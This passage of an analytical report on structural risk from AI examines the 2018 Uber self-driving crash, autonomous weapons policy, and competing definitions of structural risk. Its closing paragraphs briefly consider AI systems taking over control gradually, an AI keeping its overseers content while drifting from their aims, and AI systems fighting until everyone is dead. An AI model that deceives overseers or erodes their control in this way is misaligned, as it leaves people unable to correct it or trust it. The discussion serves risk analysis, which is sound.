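Paying the winner can still sometimes make everyone better off. In the example with *v* = 2, the platform makes 0.37 and the two users together lose 1.62. If the users paid the platform 0.5 to leave them alone, all three would be better off. The same is true of an ordinary monopoly, whose customers lose more from its high prices than it gains, because some of them stop buying. But few people would accept owing a company money for not prying into their lives, and a company that collected such payments would have a reason to threaten more people.

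Of the three cases, the phrase "no villain" fits hiring best. A manager who hires one graduate instead of three is making an ordinary business decision and may not know that other managers are doing the same. The phrase fits market concentration less well, because a developer that tries to dominate a market does so deliberately, although wanting customers isn't wicked. The developer's conduct is harder to excuse if it buys a rival to keep prices high.

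Of the three harms, loss of privacy fits the idea of structural risk worst. A data broker makes money by learning things that people would prefer to keep to themselves, so their loss of privacy is its means of making money. In the invented case of the ambulance software earlier in this report, the patients' deaths were neither the companies' aim nor their means of making money. By the legal categories used there, the broker directly intends the loss of privacy. Incentives still matter, because a broker that gave up the business would lose it to another, and they explain why there are so many brokers. But each broker still invades people's privacy deliberately.

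A legislature can break up a monopoly or ban certain sales by data brokers without the companies' consent, whereas a state that gains from an arms race can refuse to sign a treaty to limit it. Where a legislature could act and doesn't, the harm becomes what Maeve McKeown calls avoidable.

That advantage is smallest for surveillance, because the state is one of the customers. An American agency can buy records of people's movements from a broker when it would need a warrant to demand them from a telephone company. A law that banned the sale of these records would protect citizens from insurers and stalkers, but it would also deprive police forces and immigration officials of data they now use.

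## The Uber crash and autonomous weapons

In the nuclear, cyber and economic examples, AI changes the pressures on people. The other two examples in the 2019 article are a fatal crash involving a self-driving car and the development of weapons that can attack without a human decision. In these, instead, existing competition affects how people build and use AI.

### Less than six seconds in Tempe

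At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was a pedestrian, although *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* refers to "the passenger's death". The only person in the car, Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to watch the road and take control in an emergency, was unhurt.

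The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The sequence below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
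| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

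The car detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

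With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. With 1.2 seconds left, she had walked too far for that to work, and stopping in time would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. It had programmed the car to wait one second in such an emergency, so that the car could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but the car gave the operator no warning during that second. After the wait, the car could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the crash entirely. It would not, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

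Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was going 39 mph, and braked afterward. According to phone records, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down toward where she had put her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react.

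The Volvo also had collision warning and automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that with these features on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But a British research centre restaged the crash on a test track, and a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

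### Checking the 2019 account

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote nine months before the NTSB adopted its report. Their claim that the car detected Herzberg early enough to brake is misleading, because the car detected an object in time but recognised the danger too late. On a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's braking limits, would still have hit her at about 30 mph.

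Commentators who blamed the car's vision were therefore closer to the truth than the article suggests. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to expect people to cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. An early press report, repeated in SlashGear's *Uber's Pedestrian-Killing Autonomous Car Reportedly Chose Not To Stop*, said the car had ignored her because Uber had made it more tolerant of unexpected objects. The NTSB's data contradict this, showing that the car tracked her the whole time but kept predicting the wrong path.

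The article was right that Uber's engineers had turned off emergency braking on purpose. According to the NTSB, Uber disabled Volvo's system because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car's brakes could not choose between commands from two systems. Uber suppressed hard braking by its own system because it feared that false alarms would cause needless and violent manoeuvres. The NTSB's findings do not mention careers or competitors.

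The evidence of pressure comes from Business Insider, which in late 2018 interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal documents. The article's phrase "dangerous trade-offs with safety" comes from this investigation. Business Insider reported that managers feared the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close the unit, and that they were planning a demonstration ride to impress him. In November 2017 a product manager's document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were switching off the car's emergency manoeuvres.

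The timing is suggestive, but the email gave safety as the reason. The engineers argued that sudden braking or swerving could endanger other drivers, and that the operator would already have reacted to a real threat. An employee told the reporters that the change might also make the ride smoother. The threat of closure may also have eased before the crash. ABC15, relaying the New York Times, reported that people at a summit days earlier left convinced that Uber had to continue with self-driving cars.

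| Claim in the 2019 article | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The car detected Herzberg early enough to brake | It detected her at 5.6 seconds but recognised the danger at 1.2 | Changed |
| Engineers had deliberately turned emergency braking off | The NTSB found this of both Volvo's system and Uber's | Confirmed |
| They feared looking bad beside competitors | The NTSB and the engineers' email give other reasons | Unconfirmed |
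| They felt pressed to impress a chief executive who might close the unit | Employees and documents cited by Business Insider | Press reporting |

A decision the article does not mention is a better example of competitive pressure. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record problems. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars, according to the NTSB. That mattered because, according to Business Insider, the whole industry judged progress by how many miles a car drove without human help. Uber had reason to worry about that measure. Documents obtained by the news site Recode in 2017 showed that people had to take over from its cars much more often than from rivals' cars, according to Fortune (2018). Uber later admitted in a safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives".

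Corbett (2018) reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that a manager in Uber's self-driving unit had warned executives about safety days before the crash.

### What Uber could have done alone

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators poorly, and having no adequate way to deal with operators who came to trust the automation too much. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

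This looks much more like a failure by one company than like an avalanche. Uber had chosen to test without a second operator or Volvo's automatic braking, either of which would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. It had restored both when it resumed testing in December 2018. Its engineers had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of Uber's radar, and had worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority. They could presumably have done this before the crash if managers had thought it worth the time.

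Competitors also faced the same race, but they did not all make the same choice. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people per car. There is slightly better support for the more modest claim that one company's restraint barely changes the level of risk. In October 2023, while Cruise was expanding fast in San Francisco, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permits.

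The system worked only partly as designed. The one-second wait and the gentle slowing were deliberate, but the changing classifications were errors of an immature system. The crash was therefore an accident to which competitive pressure contributed indirectly, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest. AI did not create that pressure, so the answer to the first of the four tests is no.

The states' behaviour looks like the most structural part of the case. Uber moved test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company would not apply for a permit, and Arizona's governor welcomed them. A state that wants to attract an industry has a reason to require little of it, and companies can move to whichever state requires least. At the time of the crash, Arizona required no application from a company that tested with an operator in the car, and it still required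 none when the NTSB reported. Pennsylvania, influenced by the crash, began asking for a second operator or extra training in cars tested above 25 mph. A rule like that in every state would not have made any developer fall behind its competitors in test miles.

### The person closest to the crash

Uber settled a lawsuit by Herzberg's daughter and husband. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages and only listening to the show. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No one else faced charges, although Khosrowshahi had told his staff "we have screwed up" (Business Insider, *'We have screwed up'*).

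In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators of automated systems, such as Vasquez, to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, she argues, blame often falls on a human operator who had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation and its makers.

The legal outcome fits Elish's idea well, but Vasquez's degree of control is harder to judge. She would have had enough time to brake if she had been watching. She had much less control over the conditions of her job. She worked alone, at night, supervising a car on a route she had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB noted that research consistently finds people very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they watch less carefully as the automation gets better. Uber had evidence that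 this applied to its own operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules, but it still rarely checked the videos from the cameras pointed at them.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* calls the crash partly an accident, caused in part by incompetent engineers. A commenter objected that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also rejected the word "accident" in a separate statement, calling the event "a crash that was predictable and avoidable". He said everything except the time and place could have been foreseen. It would therefore have been fair to apply the Model Penal Code's test for recklessness to Uber's managers.

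A moral crumple zone also changes incentives. If the law punishes only the operator, a company saves money by replacing safeguards with an operator's attention, and it loses less when that attention fails. A crash can still hurt the company in other ways. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, and in 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora.

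### "If it turns out our adversaries do"

Armed forces also rely on people to supervise machines. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a person "on the loop", who can step in but need not approve each attack, ends up rubber-stamping what the machine does because decision times are short, machines act faster than people, and people tend to trust automation. A soldier who approves a hundred targets an hour could become a crumple zone, as Vasquez did.

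Robert Work, America's deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, is the article's example of a policymaker who knew the dangers and still felt pressure to compete. According to the Daily Herald, he said while in office that the United States would not "delegate lethal authority to a machine" except where events move too fast for people. He thought authoritarian governments would find autonomous weapons more attractive because the weapons would keep decisions in a few leaders' hands. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote him as saying that the United States would develop such weapons only if its adversaries did and their machine speed put it at a disadvantage.

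In Hot Air's *How would autonomous weapons systems work?* (2018), Work defines an autonomous weapon narrowly, as one that decides everything about who and what it destroys once a person has launched it. Breaking Defense (2017) reported a more limited American approach, in which a weapon might receive five targets in order of priority and would have to dive into the sea or destroy itself if it could not find the fifth. Work told Breaking Defense (2019) that the American military would have no interest in an unsupervised killing machine. He was more worried that commanders would trust a machine's advice, for example if a program in a Chinese command centre recommended a pre-emptive strike on American forces.

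His condition describes a stag hunt, but states can hardly check whether others are holding back. A drone steered by a pilot can look identical to one that picks its own targets, and a software update can turn one into the other. Other officials had already stopped expecting restraint. In 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, predicted that others would build such weapons and leave America at a "fundamental disadvantage". A year later General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to keep people in the decision to kill. Scharre (2018), a set of slides by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, quotes both men.

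### What governments have done since

The United States has never banned autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive, updated in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a senior review of some systems before development and again before use. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's larger numbers. It reportedly had hundreds by the deadline. In AFCEA's *A Lack of Major Movement Toward Human-Machine Teaming*, Work now argues that the military is moving too slowly and is not pursuing autonomous and robotic systems on the scale it needs.

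China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition included only weapons that nobody can stop once launched, so the ban would cover few real ones. Russia has opposed new rules. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The next year the United States also voted against a similar resolution.

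In Ukraine, the pressure toward autonomy has come more from radio jamming than from machine speed. Small attack drones need a link to their pilots, and each side jams the other's. Both have therefore fitted some drones with software that keeps steering toward the target the pilot chose after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such guidance could raise a drone's success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An improvement that large would give even a commander who doubts machines a strong reason to use it.

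A person still picks the target in most of these attacks, so they don't meet Work's definition. Jamming has also led both armies to fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed and keeps the pilot in control throughout the flight. Jamming has therefore led to more autonomy in some drones and none in others. The cables limit a drone's range and can snag, so they probably won't replace software everywhere.

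### When a supplier refuses

AI companies have tried to limit themselves. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors carried on with Maven. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. The executives who announced the change wrote about a global competition for AI leadership.

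The February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the previous section discussed in relation to surveillance, was also about weapons. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were too unreliable. It did not object to such weapons in principle, and it offered to help with research to improve the models.

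OpenAI, which stepped in within hours, said its agreement also ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published was looser, forbidding this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, and the 2023 directive requires only appropriate human judgment. OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, which makes them hard to put inside a weapon that has lost its connection. Anthropic's refusal therefore left the Pentagon with a supplier whose limits the Pentagon can largely change.

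### Which tests autonomous weapons pass

AI has changed armies' incentives, because a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is more useful than one that needs the link. Each army's choices also affect the other's. Better jamming makes autonomy more valuable, and more autonomous drones make jamming less useful, so each side has to look for other methods.

The test about intent and design has a mixed result here. Armies buy these weapons to kill, so the deaths of enemy soldiers are intended. The unintended harm would be attacks on the wrong people, or fighting that escalates before anyone can stop it. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a targeting program trained in one place will make errors with high confidence in another, and that enemies will feed it misleading data. The resulting errors are malfunctions, though an army that fears falling behind is more likely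 to accept them.

No supplier seems able to change much alone, as Google and Anthropic found. The Pentagon is different because all the American suppliers want its business. If it required a person to approve each attack, a company would lose nothing by refusing to build weapons that attack without approval. The Pentagon could not bind Russia or China, but Work's condition suggests that it could have waited to see what they did. With Replicator, it chose to move first in at least one kind of system.

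Whether a country would prefer a ban depends on its position in the war or rivalry. Many of the 166 states that voted for the 2024 resolution will never build such weapons but could easily face them. Ukraine would be worse off under a ban that both sides obeyed, because it has fewer soldiers than Russia and autonomous drones partly make up for the difference. The United States might gain from a ban in a contest with China, whose factories can build far more drones, but only if it could verify that China was complying.

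## Is structural risk a separate kind of risk?

Competition probably contributed to the Uber crash, but the crash was still an accident. Calling it structural could mean that it also belongs to another kind of risk, or only that its causes go beyond the car and its operator. Researchers disagree about whether structure is a way of looking at any risk, a kind of risk alongside misuse and accident, or a condition that makes other risks worse.

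### A way of looking at any risk

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* in 2022 partly to clear up their own confusion. When a developer has an incentive to skimp on safety and harm follows, the harm is an accident with a structural cause, and they could not tell whether to class it as an accident risk or a structural risk. They concluded that no clear line separates the two. Taking a structural perspective means asking how incentives make harmful choices more likely, even among competent people who mean well, and that question can be asked about any risk.

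They argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, or how much effort structural risk deserves compared with other risks. It does make sense to ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing people's incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures.

The shares of a risk attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer's new model has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Under pressure from competitors, the developer has a 50% chance of missing the flaw and releasing the model. Without competitors, that chance would be 10%. The risk of disaster is therefore 10% with competition and 2% without it, so competition seems to account for four fifths of the risk. But if better engineering cut the chance of a flaw from 20% to 2%, the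 risk would fall from 10% to 1%, so poor engineering seems to account for nine tenths. The two shares add up to 170% because a disaster needs both a flaw and a failure to catch it.

Krueger's view that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural has the same problem. Even if changing incentives would remove most of the danger, better engineering might also remove much of it.

Clarke later came to doubt that the categories help much, writing in a reply beneath the post that they mostly introduce "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a complicated mixture of all three. One could name each risk after what mostly causes it, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" would mean. The disaster in the example above, for instance, is mostly due to competition and also mostly due to bad engineering.

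This is good advice for harms with mixed causes, but some harms may have only one of the three causes. Clarke and Whittlestone themselves list four cases that need not involve malice or incompetence. AI could expose nuclear forces, make surveillance more profitable, or help big companies become monopolies, and competition could lead capable people to gradually hand control to AI systems. If even one of these cases is sound, the categories of misuse and accident are incomplete, and it is reasonable to want a name for what they omit.

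### A category with three types

Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute has made the fullest case for a category. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, a paper he revised in 2025, defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and use advanced AI within a wider society, including incentives, imbalances of power and chains of events in which each side reacts to the other. He sorts them into three types:

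- In antecedent structural causes, an existing condition leads to a dangerous use or failure of AI. For example, programmers have a strong tradition of publishing their work, which can put powerful models in the hands of people who remove the safeguards.
- In antecedent AI system causes, AI changes society first. Kilian's main example is the software that chooses what people see on social media, which he thinks has contributed to political polarisation.
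- In deleterious feedback loops, the effects run both ways. American distrust of China's efforts to share civilian technology with its army led to restrictions on chip sales, which in turn created a black market and spurred China to make its own chips.

The first two types roughly match Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions. Kilian adds the feedback loops, which are his best argument for a separate category. Nobody can find a loop by testing one AI system or watching one user, so he recommends methods that safety engineers rarely use, such as war games and simulations in which many artificial companies and governments react to one another over thousands of runs.

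The boundaries of the category are much less convincing. Kilian writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so the third type isn't distinct from the other two, and he admits that deciding which cause came first is a chicken-and-egg problem. His examples of AI changing society include people using AI to design a biological weapon, which is a clear case of misuse. He includes this because cheap, easy tools let many more people attempt such things. That is true, but Brundage and colleagues made the same point about spear phishing in a report on malicious use.

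Kilian also holds that most AI risks have "structural underpinnings". He cites Krueger and Clarke for the related view that most AI risks are inherently structural, but Clarke and Whittlestone had argued that it makes no sense to say what proportion of risks is structural. A category that underlies most of the others can't do much to distinguish risks. Kilian partly concedes this when he says that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective, and he ends by grouping structural risks, accidents and misuse together.

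His proposed "structural risk index" has a similar problem. It would combine scores for how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armies build it into their work, how well governments and companies regulate it, and how much people depend on it. Kilian says it would measure the forces behind risks rather than the risks themselves. But the spread of AI would raise the score whether hospitals were using it to read scans or rival armies were using it to find each other's missiles. The index doesn't directly measure whether anyone now has more to gain from a dangerous choice, which is the change the 2019 article was about.

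### A condition that feeds other risks

Another approach treats competitive pressure as a cause of many risks rather than a risk itself. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) distinguishes risks from risk factors, which are conditions that make risks more likely or more harmful. It lists competition between developers as one of four societal risk factors. The others are regulators' difficulty in keeping up, a lack of transparency that makes liability hard to assign, and the difficulty of tracking how people use AI.

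The interim edition attributes the pressure to AI developers' increasing returns to scale. A developer that quickly builds the best model might capture much of the market, so developers have a strong incentive to hurry and little incentive to spend on precautions. Countries may also compete by loosening their rules to attract AI companies, much as Arizona welcomed Uber's test cars.

This splits the 2019 article's examples, with rivalry between developers classed as a risk factor and job loss, market concentration and loss of privacy classed under "systemic risks". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar split, with race dynamics and collective action problems in one part and mass unemployment and concentrated power in another.

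The best argument for this view is that it avoids counting the same harm twice. Smoking causes heart attacks and lung cancer, so a table of deaths that listed smoking alongside them would count many deaths twice. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, show how this can happen with AI. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, one of which was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems.

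On average, the experts rated competitive dynamics as severe as dangerous AI capabilities, and as severe as weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody took further precautions. But if a company rushed to release a model that then caused a catastrophe, the event could count under both competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities.

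This matters to anyone combining the estimates. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing this conclusion, because they did not ask the experts for a combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

Their results also hint that different structural harms need different remedies. When the experts imagined cost-effective precautions by companies and governments, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about 10 points to 7%. Their estimate for power centralisation fell less, from 18% to 11%, and their estimate for inequality and unemployment was also 11% with these precautions. In their comments, the experts blamed persistent risks largely on conditions such as economies of scale in computing.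 This is weak evidence, since each expert may have imagined different precautions.

Bengio and colleagues kept a "systemic" category in 2026 but defined it by scale, as risks from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. This definition includes harms that aren't structural, because structural harms depend on how people respond to one another. For example, one of their systemic risks is that people who rely on AI tools may think less critically, which could happen to a single user who had no contact with other people.

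European law uses "systemic" differently again, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the four systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for such models: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues treat all four as malicious use or malfunction, so "systemic" can't be read as a synonym for "structural" in every document.

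The risk-factor view also has a gap. A risk factor has to make some other harm more likely, and competition doesn't do that in the layoffs model. The software works, the firms use it lawfully, and the harm comes from the competition itself.

### Queues at the checkout

The dispute is partly about whether competition is one more cause of a disaster, alongside a technical flaw and the engineer who missed it, or whether it explains why one engineer or another would have missed the flaw. Philosophers have considered both possibilities, mostly in cases that don't involve AI.

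Suppose thirty customers are waiting at five supermarket checkouts, six at each. We could explain the equal queues by tracing how each customer chose one, perhaps because they saw a gap on the left or followed a friend. Or we could say that people move to a shorter queue whenever they see one, so the queues even out however people first line up.

The philosopher Elliott Sober called the second kind of account an equilibrium explanation, in a 1983 paper of that name. His main example was the biologist R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. When males are scarce, each has more offspring on average, so parents who produce extra sons have more grandchildren, and the numbers even out. When females are scarce, the reverse happens. Fisher's account shows that any of a wide range of histories would have led to the present ratio. Sober argued that it is not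 a causal explanation, because it does not describe the events that produced that ratio.

Now suppose the manager closes two checkouts, leaving three queues of ten. People wait longer because of the closures, and reopening the checkouts would fix that, so the closures are a cause in the ordinary sense. But they did not put any particular customer in any particular queue.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described causes like this in two 1992 papers, *Structural Explanation in Social Theory* and *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*. In one of their examples, a closed flask cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule may have broken the glass, but if it had missed, another would almost certainly have broken it. The high temperature made a crack almost certain without itself striking the glass. In Jackson and Pettit's term, it "programs" for the crack. They argued that an account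 of the molecule and an account of the temperature give us different information, and that we need not choose between them.

Jackson and Pettit's point explains why a list of risks double-counts harm if it gives competition its own row. When hot water cracks a flask, the temperature is not one more molecule that hit the glass. Likewise, competition does not add its own disasters to the ones caused by hurried developers. But competition is still real, and reducing it could prevent future disasters, just as lowering the temperature could save the next flask.

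In an example from Sally Haslanger's *What Is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2016), Lisa and Larry are equally talented and believe in equality, but when they have a baby, Lisa gives up her job because women earn less than men. We could explain her choice by what she believed and wanted, but Haslanger argues that we also need to mention her position in society, because it limited her options and would have limited those of anyone else in it. A position can explain why whoever is tenth in a supermarket queue has a long wait, but not why a particular person is tenth.

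We need both kinds of explanation for the nuclear crisis game. When better detection raises the payoff of a surprise attack, it is a cause in the same way that closing the checkouts is. Whether war follows may also depend on how suspicious the governments are.

With a payoff of 5, the war has an equilibrium explanation like Sober's, because no amount of trust would have prevented it. With a payoff of 3.8 it doesn't, because two governments that trusted each other a little more would have stayed at peace, and a historian would have to explain why these two did not. An outcome is therefore more structural when a wider range of people and histories would have led to it. A war between the fearful, peace-loving states that Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried about would be less structural, since their choices still depend on how much they trust each other.

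### Does the word cover too much?

Incentives contribute to almost every harm, so their presence isn't enough to make a harm structural. Haslanger's emphasis on positions suggests a stricter test, which is whether the harm would still be likely if another competent and well-meaning person or company were in the same position. If such a person replaced a terrorist who is using an AI model to design a virus, there would probably be no attack. If Cruise had been running Uber's tests in Tempe, it would probably have put a second person in the car. In the layoffs model, though, replacing one firm with another wouldn't change the outcome, so the harm passes the test.

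The cases that people call structural may still have little in common. Chin responds by giving up on categories and describing each risk along seven dimensions: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, whether people or AI systems cause the harm, whether one party or several are involved, whether the causes are linear or involve feedback and cascades, whether the harm reaches outsiders, and whether it is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one. Chin does not discuss the cases below, so the entries apply Chin's definitions of these dimensions to what is known or assumed about each case.

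| Case | Is the harm intended? | Parties | Causal path | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | No | Mainly one company | Linear | Direct |
| Layoffs that shrink a market | No | Several | Linear | Follows from lost pay |
| First strike after better detection | The strike is, the wider war is not | Several | Feedback between fears | Follows from fear |
| Sale of personal data | Yes, by the buyer | Several | Feedback between sellers | Direct |

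The only thing all four cases have in common is that they harm outsiders, and a polluting factory does that too. This supports the complaint that the concept is a catch-all. But the three cases other than the Uber crash share something else important. In each, the harm comes from what several parties do in response to one another or to the same pressure.

Chin equates structural risks with non-linear paths, which include feedback and cascades. That would leave out the layoffs model, where each lost job costs the industry the same amount and there is no feedback. Applying Chin's dimensions also takes careful judgement. Chin classes chemical and biological attacks as harms mostly confined to those directly involved, though most of the victims would be bystanders.

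Some people now use "structural" for harms that need no change in incentives. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 software tools for AI agents, uses the same four risk areas as Shah and colleagues. Its structural examples include agents that flood emergency phone lines and financial agents that all withdraw money at once. These agents act alike because they were trained similarly, not because anyone's payoffs have changed. Each call or withdrawal could be reasonable, so neither misuse nor accident describes the result well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of incentives doesn't describe it either.

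Stein wrote in March 2026 that such risks from agents were mostly theoretical and had not yet materialised, but that agents were becoming more able to cause them. Tools that let agents change things, rather than only read or analyse them, had grown from 27% to 65% of tool use in 16 months. The 2010 flash crash shows that much simpler programs can together disrupt a market.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions also differ in how well they fit the risk-factor view. When structure affects AI, the pressure is on AI, and almost any dangerous product could take its place. Drug companies and aircraft makers also have reasons to cut corners, which can lead to unsafe drugs and crashes. The harm is still an accident or misuse, so this direction fits the view well. When AI affects structure, AI is the source of the pressure, and the eventual harm may involve no AI at all. If any cases need their own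 category, they are mostly in this second direction.

In a race to build AGI, causation runs in both directions. AI creates a prize worth hurrying for, and hurrying makes AI less safe. Kilian's feedback loop describes this better than either direction alone. But in most of the race models, the disaster comes from a system that its developers failed to make safe, which makes it an accident no matter how much competition contributed.

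### Cases that neither misuse nor accident can describe

A harm falls outside both categories only if every AI system involved worked as its makers and users intended and nobody used one for a harmful purpose. The economic traps meet this condition most easily. In the layoffs model and in the example of firms that stop training juniors, the software works as intended and each manager makes an ordinary business decision. The actual decline in junior hiring would also qualify if AI caused it, but researchers still disagree about how much of the decline AI caused.

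The ambulance example qualifies too, however reckless the managers may have been, because the software worked and the companies wanted contracts, not deaths.

War is harder to classify. Suppose a government strikes first because it fears that a rival's AI has found its submarines. The strike is deliberate violence, but the weapons need not use AI, and the detector worked as intended. Neither category covers AI's part in such a war, unless the rival built the detector to threaten or disarm its opponent, which would be misuse. The same is true when a government breaks into a rival's network to protect itself and the rival mistakes the intrusion for preparation to attack. Steven Byrnes imagines two AI systems that faithfully fight for their countries until everyone is dead. They also fall outside both categories if both governments were only defending themselves.

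Of the four cases Clarke and Whittlestone listed, monopoly is a structural risk, although the company that wins the market gains from it. Loss of privacy is only partly structural. A user who shares data that reveal something about a friend isn't misusing anything, but a broker who sells the information, or an agency that uses it to track critics, often is.

The gradual loss of control to AI systems is the most disputed case. If the boards in Critch's story understand the AI's warning and still let it act alone so they can keep up with rivals, the AI has done what they asked, and the harm is neither misuse nor an accident. If the AI keeps them content while it drifts away from what they want, Christiano is right to call it misaligned, and the loss of control is an accident.
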